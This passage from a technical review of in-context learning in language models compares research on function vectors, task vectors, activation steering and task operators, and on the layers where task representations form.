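| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

On four of the six tasks, the vectors rebuilt from 100 words hardly work, although they match the intended distribution almost perfectly. Todd and colleagues infer that a function vector contains necessary information beyond its top words. This supports the two-process view, because a vector can favour the same top words as a function vector without making the model do the task.

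The argument is weaker for capitals, where 100 words were enough for 58.1%. A list of 100 words could include a large share of the roughly 200 capitals, but only a small share of all antonyms or French translations. Some of the failures may therefore be due to missing answers rather than missing information about the task. For capitals, a push toward city names often seems to be enough for the later layers to pick out the right city. The same push added after the last layer would favour "Moscow" for every country, unless the state already preferred another city.

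In the last column, the rebuilt vector recovers most of the accuracy for antonyms and almost all of it for French. This doesn't show that vocabulary is nearly sufficient, because matching all 50,000 probabilities is a much stricter condition than favouring the answer words. A hidden state in GPT-J has only 4,096 entries, so a vector that matched every probability exactly would be almost the same as the original, except possibly in length. The French function vector also decodes to nonsense, so the accuracy its rebuilt version recovers doesn't come from a list of likely French words.

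Capitals are odd here too, because the vector rebuilt from the whole vocabulary gave lower accuracy than the one rebuilt from 100 words. Accuracy varied a lot between runs for both, with standard deviations of 15 and 18 points, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Changing the answer words but not the task

Another approach is to keep the texts and the rule but change the answer words. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang and colleagues replaced each label with a symbol, such as "@" for "negative" and "#" for "positive" on SST-2. They used the same substitutions in all the demonstrations, so a model could still learn the rule.

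In Llama 2 70B, averaged over six datasets, accuracy fell and the measures of alignment rose much less in the later layers, almost as if the prompt had no demonstrations. But the effective dimension still rose and then fell, which happens only with demonstrations. So the demonstrations still made the hidden states concentrate along fewer directions, even though the states no longer aligned strongly with the answers.

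This is mild evidence for the two-process view, because the demonstrations affected later layers in a way that did not depend on strong label alignment. But the states could instead have concentrated along the directions of meaningful words such as "positive", which a measure based on the symbols would miss. The model may also have failed to learn which symbol went with which class, in which case alignment would be weak because the model often had no right answer to align with. Using symbols also changes the task somewhat, since the model has to learn an arbitrary pairing as well as the original distinction.

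The digit labels in the previous section gave stronger evidence. With those labels, Llama 3 8B still needed its mapping heads but not its original label-set heads. So at least some of the components that classify the text can stay the same when the answer words change.

### Steering and demonstrations as changes to one belief

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes demonstrations and steering (adding a vector to hidden states) as two ways of changing the model's belief in a concept, such as a persona. The paper expresses this belief as the odds of the concept against its alternative. Demonstrations provide evidence for the concept, while steering changes how likely the concept was before any evidence.

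By Bayes' rule, the log odds after seeing evidence are the log odds beforehand plus a term for the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues assume that steering adds a constant amount for each unit of the vector's strength, and that each further example adds a little less than the one before. This gives

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $o$ is the odds of the concept, $m$ the strength of steering, $N$ the number of examples and $b$ the initial log odds. They fit $a$, $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $b$ to the model's behaviour.

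Suppose that $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Without steering, the odds become even when $\sqrt{N} = 6$, which takes 36 examples. If steering adds 3 to the log odds, only 9 examples are needed. Moderate steering can therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed to change the model's behaviour.

Their main experiments asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether it would say various statements, after up to 128 example questions answered in the voice of a persona, such as a psychopathic one. The steering vectors were differences between the average hidden states for two contrasting sets of prompts. At steering strengths left out of the fit, the predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 across five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples it took for the persona's answer to become the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97.

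This is a very good fit, but it can't decide between the two views. With only "Yes" and "No" as possible answers, the log odds of "Yes" are just the difference between the two logits:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})} = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$$

If steering and demonstrations each add to the logit difference between the persona's answer and the other one, their effects on the log odds will add up, whether or not they act on a shared representation. This would also produce the S-shaped curves that Bigelow and colleagues observed as steering became stronger, because a softmax turns a steadily growing logit difference into an S-shaped probability curve.

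The design of the questions is more informative, because the persona would answer "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half. If the model initially prefers the wrong answer for the persona in both halves, a fixed push toward "Yes" would help with one half and hurt the other equally, so it could never raise the average probability of the persona's answer above 50%. Steering did help raise the average above 50%, with fewer examples than the model needed without steering. The vectors must therefore have changed something that later layers combined with the content of each statement.

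This fits Yan and colleagues' persona experiment, in which the same model's hidden states converged at layer 12 and had split by answer at layer 32. Here the model seems to represent the persona first and work out "Yes" or "No" afterwards.

Bigelow and colleagues report similar results for a task in which the labels "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative" swap meanings. The ordinary and swapped versions have the same answer words, and no fixed change to the logits can swap the labels, for the same reason it can't produce antonyms.

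The belief account has some gaps. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct, a small model from Microsoft. When Bigelow and colleagues scaled the vectors to the same length, those computed from prompts with several examples were weaker than those from a single question, and the researchers have no explanation for this. They also tested only one way to build steering vectors, and their theory covers only concepts with a single alternative. A persona is also broader than a rule that maps inputs to outputs, so these results may not carry over to antonyms or translation.

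### An experiment to separate the two views

Depth alone can't show whether steering toward the answer words is separate from inferring the task. In Llama 2 70B, label alignment on SST-2 begins close to the layer where function vectors work well. We would expect this overlap if later layers rewrite one representation, but two processes could also occur in the same layers, since each layer has 64 attention heads.

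On balance, the evidence favours the two-process view for tasks where the answer words don't determine the rule, including antonyms, personas and swapped labels. For sentiment classification, raising the probability of two fixed labels explains so much of the improvement that most experiments on it can't distinguish between the two views. The evidence that later layers rotate vectors toward the answer words comes from this kind of task.

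A better test would vary the rule and the answer words independently. Take film reviews and two rules: whether the review is favourable, and whether it mentions the acting. Use two pairs of labels, "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false". Now give the model demonstrations of the favourable rule with "yes" and "no", and inject a vector from prompts that demonstrate the acting rule with "true" and "false". The vector should be an average over many queries, so that it doesn't carry the answer to any one of them. For a favourable review that doesn't mention the acting, each possible answer would mean something different:

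| Answer | Rule | Labels | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | Favourable | From the demonstrations | The vector had no effect |
| "no" | Acting | From the demonstrations | The vector changed only the rule |
| "true" | Favourable | From the vector | The vector changed only the labels |
| "false" | Acting | From the vector | The vector changed both |

The two-process view predicts that injection will mostly give "no" at some layers and perhaps "true" at later ones. The one-process view predicts few such mixed answers at any layer. The test would need both favourable and unfavourable reviews, each with and without a mention of the acting, because otherwise a general push toward "no" would look like a change of rule.

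If the answer were mostly "false", the result would be harder to interpret, because one vector could contain separate information about the rule and the labels. To test this, one could remove the part of the vector in the label subspace and inject the rest. If the model then followed the acting rule but answered "yes" or "no", the rule and the labels would be separable.

The antonym experiment by Opiełka and colleagues was a partial version of this test, since the concept vector from French word pairs conveyed the relation without conveying French. But the prompt already contained English antonym pairs, and concept vectors had almost no effect without demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that a vector can introduce a new rule without steering toward the answer words.

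## Does the pattern hold across tasks, model sizes and training?

The best-known layer numbers come from different models, tasks and methods. The table sets the main ones side by side.

| Source | Model and task | Layer | Relative depth | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 0.32 | Where they chose to add function vectors |
| Todd and colleagues | GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 0.34 | Where they chose to add function vectors |
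| Todd and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 0.33 | Where they chose to add function vectors |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | Gemma 1 2B | 12 of 18 | 0.67 | Where they chose to add averaged arrow states |
| Tikhonov and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, many tasks | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | Where overwriting the final arrow's state works best |
| Sia and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, French to English | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | Where masking the demonstrations stops doing harm |
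| Sia and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, English to French | 18 of 32 | 0.56 | Where masking the demonstrations stops doing harm |
| Sia and colleagues | BLOOM 3B, translation | 15–20 of 30 | 0.50–0.67 | Where masking the demonstrations stops doing harm |
| Sia and colleagues | GPT-Neo 2.7B, translation | 25 of 32 | 0.78 | Where masking the demonstrations stops doing harm |
| *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* | Llama 3.1 8B, bitwise logic | 13 of 32 | 0.41 | Where hidden states cluster most clearly by task |
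| *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* | Llama 3.1 8B, parts of speech | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | Where hidden states cluster most clearly by task |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, film reviews | 21 of 80 | 0.26 | Where a label first appears among the decoded words |

The three function-vector depths agree closely because Todd and colleagues chose them, after finding that adding a vector about a third of the way up the model works well. Others have since adopted this rule, including Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025). They add their vectors at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B, although that depth turned out to be a poor choice in the base version of the 8B model. A figure of one third in a new paper may therefore be copied from earlier work rather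 than measured again.

The remaining numbers aren't interchangeable either. With masking, the task may have reached the query's tokens gradually, over many layers below the one in the table. The last row concerns the answer words, not the task. The two entries for Llama 2 70B also differ in kind. Layer 21 is where a label was measured to appear in ordinary runs on film reviews, while layer 26 is the setting Todd and colleagues used for inserting function vectors on other tasks. The two entries therefore don't show that the model finds its answer before it has worked out the task.

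Comparing methods makes more sense within a single model, or nearly so. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers. Clustering by task and Yan and colleagues' fit to the task vectors both peak between layers 13 and 15, within the range that injection and masking give (13 to 16). These methods have little in common and the tasks differed, so it is impressive that they agree to within about three layers. The clustering is also more than something an observer can read. When *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* replaced the states at layers 13 and 15 with states for the right or the wrong task, accuracy rose or fell accordingly. (There is an exception to the agreement. The difference vectors in *Steerable but Not Decodable* work best at layers 2 to 8.)

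The same method gives widely different results in different models. Masking levels off at 0.41 in Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.78 in GPT-Neo, a much larger gap than the one between methods in the Llama models.

### A fixed layer or a fixed fraction?

In Hendel and colleagues' results, the injection curves peak at a similar layer number in all three LLaMA models. This suggests that larger models do not represent a task at the same relative depth as smaller ones. If they did, the peak in the 60-layer LLaMA 30B would be at nearly twice the layer number of the peak in the 32-layer LLaMA 7B.

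Todd and colleagues' three layer settings rise in proportion to the number of layers, but the researchers chose these settings, so they don't establish that the pattern holds across model sizes. Their layer sweeps are better evidence. In both Llama 2 13B and Llama 2 70B, function vectors stop working at a relative depth between 0.5 and 0.63.

Both findings may be right, because they concern different limits. Hendel's method needs a state that already represents the task, and forming one might take a fairly constant number of layers in models of any size. Function vectors stop working past the layers that can still apply a task, and those layers may extend further up in a deeper network. But the two groups tested different model families with different vectors, so this is only a guess.

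There is evidence that larger models can also keep more tasks available at once. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) mixed ten examples of each of six tasks in one prompt. The tasks were to copy a two-digit number, negate it, double it, square it, add one to it, or subtract one from it. They counted how many of the six correct answers were among the model's six most probable outputs. In the Qwen-1.5 family, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, larger models generally got more of them. This result doesn't show at which layer the models keep the tasks available.

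### What a single vector can't express

In Llama 3 8B, the task vectors from mixed prompts lie between the vectors for the separate tasks, roughly where the proportions of examples would put them. Xiong, Cai and colleagues also built such blends directly from the vectors $v_1$ and $v_2$ for two tasks:

$$v_\lambda = \lambda v_1 + (1 - \lambda) v_2$$

Inserting the blended vector made the model favour the answers to both tasks, but it also gave irrelevant words more probability than a mixed prompt did. So even here, one vector reproduced only part of the demonstrations' effect.

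A harder case is a task in which the model has to pick the right one of two rules for each query. Take the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where lower-case letters become capitals and capitals become lower case. The answer is "d". In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues predicted that a single task vector would fail here. They conjecture that an injected vector acts like one demonstration, blended from all the demonstrations in the original prompt. In a simplified transformer with no softmax in its attention, a blended demonstration with input $\bar{x}$ and output $\bar{y}$ gives the model this estimate of the rule:

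$$W = \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^{\top}, \qquad Wx = \bar{y}\,(\bar{x} \cdot x)$$

Whatever the query $x$, the output is a multiple of the same vector $\bar{y}$. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one.

For the letter task, suppose (1, 0) stands for lower case and (0, 1) for upper case. The rule has to swap these vectors, but a rank-one matrix sends both to multiples of one vector. If it sent both to (0, 1), for example, every output would be a capital, which is right for half the letters.

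The argument applies to any rank-one $W$ that sends $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$. Since $W$ is rank-one, $x$ and $y$ lie on the same line, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must return $x$, so $c$ is either $1$ or $-1$. A rank-one rule can therefore copy its input or reverse its sign, but it can't swap any other pair.

LLaMA 7B behaved much as the argument predicts. With ten demonstrations, it scored 1.00 on converting lower case to upper case, on the reverse, and on swapping the case. With a task vector instead, it scored 0.91 and 0.99 on the two one-way tasks but only 0.55 on the swap, where it usually produced the right letter but in the right case only about half the time. With a task vector for copying letters, which corresponds to $c = 1$, it scored 0.98.

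The vector also did fairly well on antonyms, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.83 for demonstrations. Dong and colleagues explain this by treating antonyms as the case $c = -1$. That explanation is less convincing, because it assumes the model represents "happy" and "sad" as opposites in sign but does not represent upper and lower case that way. Other swaps are hard even with demonstrations. When LLaMA 7B had to translate French words into English and English words into French in the same prompt, it scored 0.54 with demonstrations and 0.35 with the vector, so only part of the failure comes from using a vector.

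Results from Llama 13B make it doubtful that a task vector helps only as much as one ordinary demonstration. On knowledge tasks, a vector taken from ten demonstrations scored 68.8% and a single real demonstration scored 69.5%. But on linguistic tasks such as plurals and past tenses, the vector scored 85.2% and a single demonstration scored 56.2%. The vector may do better there because a blend of ten examples is clearer than any one of them. The conjecture allows this, but the comparison doesn't test it.

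### Replaying the effect of demonstrations at every layer

If one vector is too little, how much would be enough? Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, start from an exact description of what demonstrations do to an attention head. Let $u$ be the head's output at some token of the query, and $u'$ its output when a mask hides the demonstrations. Then

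$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $w$ is the share of attention that the head gives to everything except the demonstrations, and $b$ is what it fetches from the demonstrations. For example, suppose the head gives 70% of its attention to the demonstrations, where the average value is 5, and 30% to other tokens, where the average value is 2. Then $w = 0.3$, $u' = 2$ and $b = 0.7 \times 5 = 3.5$, so the output is 4.1.

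The equation is exact for any single input. To make it reusable, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues average $w$ and $b$ over up to 32 prompts for the same task, then apply the averages in every head when the model runs without demonstrations. They call the result a task operator. Unlike a function vector, it changes the hidden state by an amount that depends on the query, because $w$ multiplies the head's output for that query.

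The table gives accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, which the model solves step by step in writing.

| Task | No demonstrations | Task vector | Function vector | Task operator | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1.6% | 53.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 71.1% |
| Upper case | 0.0% | 88.3% | 50.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Reversing a sequence | 0.0% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 51.6% | 48.4% |
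| Removing duplicates | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| GSM8K | 37.9% | 41.3% | 41.7% | 75.8% | 80.1% |

Single vectors recover much of the benefit of demonstrations on the first two tasks and almost none of it on the other three. A task operator acts in all layers and at all kinds of token, so its success doesn't show which layers or tokens matter. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues tested this by switching the operator off at one layer and one token at a time. For upper case, the effect is concentrated in certain layers at the prompt template's fixed tokens. For reversing a sequence, it is spread over the template and the content of the query. For removing duplicates, it is mainly at the generated tokens, especially in the middle layers.

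Results were similar in Qwen3 4B. Confining an operator to the template tokens left its translation accuracy unchanged at 67.2%, but reduced its accuracy on reversing a sequence from 39.1% to 7.8%. For a task like reversal, a search for the layer at which the last token represents the task leaves out most of the token positions that matter.

When they kept only $w$ or only $b$ at the template tokens, accuracy fell to zero on all the tasks except the reasoning ones. This shows that the two halves of an operator fail when separated, but it is little evidence about other vectors. Adding a vector can be enough, since an ordinary function vector scored 94.5% on upper case in the same model.

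### Finding a negation and finding what it negates

A single vector can also fail to capture a task that looks simple. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) compared two tasks about sentences such as "I do not call customer service often": picking out the negating word, and finding its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates (here, "call customer service often"). They tested GPT-J and Qwen3 4B, counting only sentences that the model got right with ten demonstrations.

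The vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 4B when the task was to pick out the negating word. Results for identifying the scope of the negation ranged from 0 to 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the output format. Yanaka and Yamamoto acknowledge that the harder judgement and the longer output could both explain the lower results.

Function vectors worked best in the middle layers, as usual, but Hendel-style task vectors worked best in late layers, where they normally fail. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that late layers contain more abstract information, and that overwriting a state removes errors that adding a vector would leave in place. A simpler explanation may be that the data contain only three negating words, "not", "no" and "n't". A late state copied from another prompt may already contain that prompt's answer, and if the answer is "not", it will also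 be right for many other sentences. Their simple baseline for this task scored 64.7%, slightly more than either model did with ten demonstrations. The late-layer result is therefore weak evidence that late layers can apply a task.

### Instructions instead of demonstrations

All these tasks come from examples, but people often give models instructions instead. Davidson and colleagues asked whether the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" leads to the same internal representation as a list of countries and capitals. They adapted Todd and colleagues' search for function-vector heads to instructions. Instructions have no example answers to shuffle, so for the uninformative prompt they used either unrelated text of similar probability or an instruction for a different task. They mainly tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on 50 of Todd and colleagues'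 datasets.

In the best models, adding one of the resulting vectors to a prompt with neither instruction nor examples raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. But the strongest heads for instructions were mostly different from the strongest heads for demonstrations. The top 20 of each had seven heads in common in the 3B models and four in the 8B models. Chance alone would give an average of less than one shared head in the 8B models, so the two mechanisms overlap, but only slightly.

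Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information, though in some cases adding the same vector twice worked about as well. Heads found with instructions were fairly useful for building a vector from demonstrations, while heads found with demonstrations were less useful for building one from instructions.

Instruction tuning has different effects on how models process instructions and demonstrations. In the base models, the heads that mattered only for instructions were on average several layers deeper than the demonstration heads, but in the instruction-tuned versions the average depths were almost the same. Davidson and colleagues found no comparable change in how the shared heads responded to demonstrations. This agrees with the masking results, in which chat training did not noticeably move the layer where Llama models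 no longer depend on the demonstrations.

Davidson and colleagues say they can't rule out that instructions and demonstrations share a task representation that their method misses. That possibility is worth taking seriously because Opiełka and colleagues found that the heads with the largest causal effects tend to carry the format of a prompt along with the task. A search for such heads would find different ones for instructions and demonstrations even if other heads represented the task in the same way for both.

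### Models trained from scratch

Pretrained language models are trained on so much text that it is hard to know why a task representation forms where it does. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, instead trained small transformers on artificial tasks. In the simplest setup, each prompt contains pairs of an input $x$ and an output $y = w \cdot x$, and the task is the list of six weights $w$, which the prompt does not give. They looked for a task vector in the hidden states at the outputs $y$. To test a candidate vector, they copied it into a placeholder token at the start of a prompt that contained only a new query.

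In a three-layer model, the task vector reduced the mean squared error to about 0.25, from about 1.2 for random predictions. The best layer was usually the second. This is weak evidence that the task is represented late, because the method could only usefully compare the first two layers. The placeholder isn't the token that produces the answer, so a vector placed there after the third layer can't reach the query.

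In models with four or more layers, the task vector for the same problem no longer stood out at any single layer. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a deeper model may be able to compute the solution directly in one pass and so have less need to store the weights in between. In some models, the task vector was clearest after about four examples and became less distinct with more, although the model's ordinary predictions did not get worse.

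The best layer also depended on the task. In six-layer models, it was layer 3 for predicting $\sin(w \cdot x)$. A third task used whole numbers and the rule $ax + b$ (keeping only the remainder after division by 1,000), with three possible values each for $a$ and $b$. The paper's main text gives the fifth layer as the best for this task, but a caption gives the last. The fifth is more plausible, for the same reason as before. With that reading, the relative depth in six-layer models ranges from 0.50 to 0.83 depending on the task alone.

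The position of the vector in the prompt also depended on training. Hendel and colleagues found task vectors at the arrow between input and output, but in these small models, putting a separator between $x$ and $y$ prevented task vectors from forming. Yang, Lin and colleagues suspect that a pretrained model uses the arrow because it has learned what arrows mean, while the arrow is only an extra token in a fixed place for a new model.

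They then showed that they could choose the layer where the task vector forms by adding a second term to the training objective. This term rewarded the model for answering correctly when it had only the query and a vector from a layer picked in advance. In eight-layer models, ordinary training produced nearly useless task vectors. With the extra term, vectors from intermediate and later layers worked almost as well as demonstrations, but vectors from the first layer did not. Performance with ordinary demonstrations stayed about the same wherever the vector formed. So beyond the first layer, the transformer design doesn't seem to require a task representation at any particular depth.

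### When do extra layers help?

*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) offers a theory of why a model might build up a task representation over several layers. The theory treats the task as a hidden vector $\theta$ that the model has to infer from its examples. Each layer combines information from the examples into $d$ numbers, which are measurements of $\theta$. The function vector is the list of all the measurements so far. To compare shallow and deep models fairly, the theory fixes the total number of measurements, so a model with $L$ layers and $d$ measurements per layer is compared with a one-layer model with $dL$ measurements.

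A single layer has to choose all its measurements at once. A deep model can look at the first results before choosing the next measurement, but this is an advantage only if the results change what is worth measuring. For the task $y = \theta \cdot x$ plus noise, with $\theta$ drawn from a Gaussian distribution, they don't. The uncertainty that remains about $\theta$ is

$$C = C_0 - C_0 A^{\top}\big[A\,(C_0 + \tau^2 I)\,A^{\top}\big]^{\dagger} A\,C_0$$

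where $C_0$ is the uncertainty at the start, $A$ lists what the model measured, $\tau^2$ is the noise and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. The results of the measurements appear nowhere in the formula. The model could have chosen all its measurements in advance, and one layer is as good as many.

Extra layers help when the possible tasks form a tree. A tree with three levels of branching has seven branching points and eight end points. Each branching point is a separate coordinate of $\theta$, and each task combines the three coordinates on the path to one end point. A three-layer model can first measure the top coordinate, which shows whether the path goes left or right. It then measures the one relevant coordinate at the second level, then the one at the third. A single layer with three measurements has to select them before the relevant branch is identified, so it has to spread them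 over all seven coordinates.

In this account, the attention layers collect the measurements, and the MLPs between them use the results so far to determine what is collected next. Raj and Reddy report that small trained transformers with simplified attention matched the theory's predictions. By altering the intermediate function vectors' influence on attention, they confirmed that these vectors control what later layers exchange.

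Tasks in language may well have a structure of this kind. A model could first identify the task as translation and then identify the target language. In Gemma 1 2B, translation tasks share a feature, while the particular language seems to be represented separately. This would help explain why task representations form gradually and not in the first layer. But the theory doesn't predict that they will be complete a third or half of the way through the layers, and Raj and Reddy did not test it on language models.

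### Newer and different kinds of model

The models in the table of depths all date from before 2025. Most measurements of newer models are on small ones. Yan and colleagues' fit to the task vectors peaks in the middle third of the layers in OLMo 3 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B, as it does in most of the older models they tested.

None of the models in the table was trained to reason at length before answering. For models that were, the question may need to change, because a model that writes out several hundred words of working could use the task at many positions, not just one. The closest evidence comes from the task operators in Qwen3 4B. When Xiong, Sinha and colleagues stopped applying the operator to the words the model was generating, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 77.3% on GSM8K and from 33.3% to 23.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It hardly changed on MATH500, a set of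 harder mathematics problems. Demonstrations can therefore keep influencing the model well after it has started to answer, but the layer maps for these operators cover converting to upper case, reversing and removing duplicates, not reasoning.

The table's models are also all dense, meaning that every token passes through the same weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, prove that such a model can send queries for different tasks to different experts, but their proof covers only a single-layer model, so it can't show at what depth the task matters. If larger models do the same, the task would affect which weights process a token as well as what its hidden state contains.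 Copying a hidden state from one run to another could then change which experts the later layers use, and an injection experiment would have to record which experts were used to explain why a vector worked.
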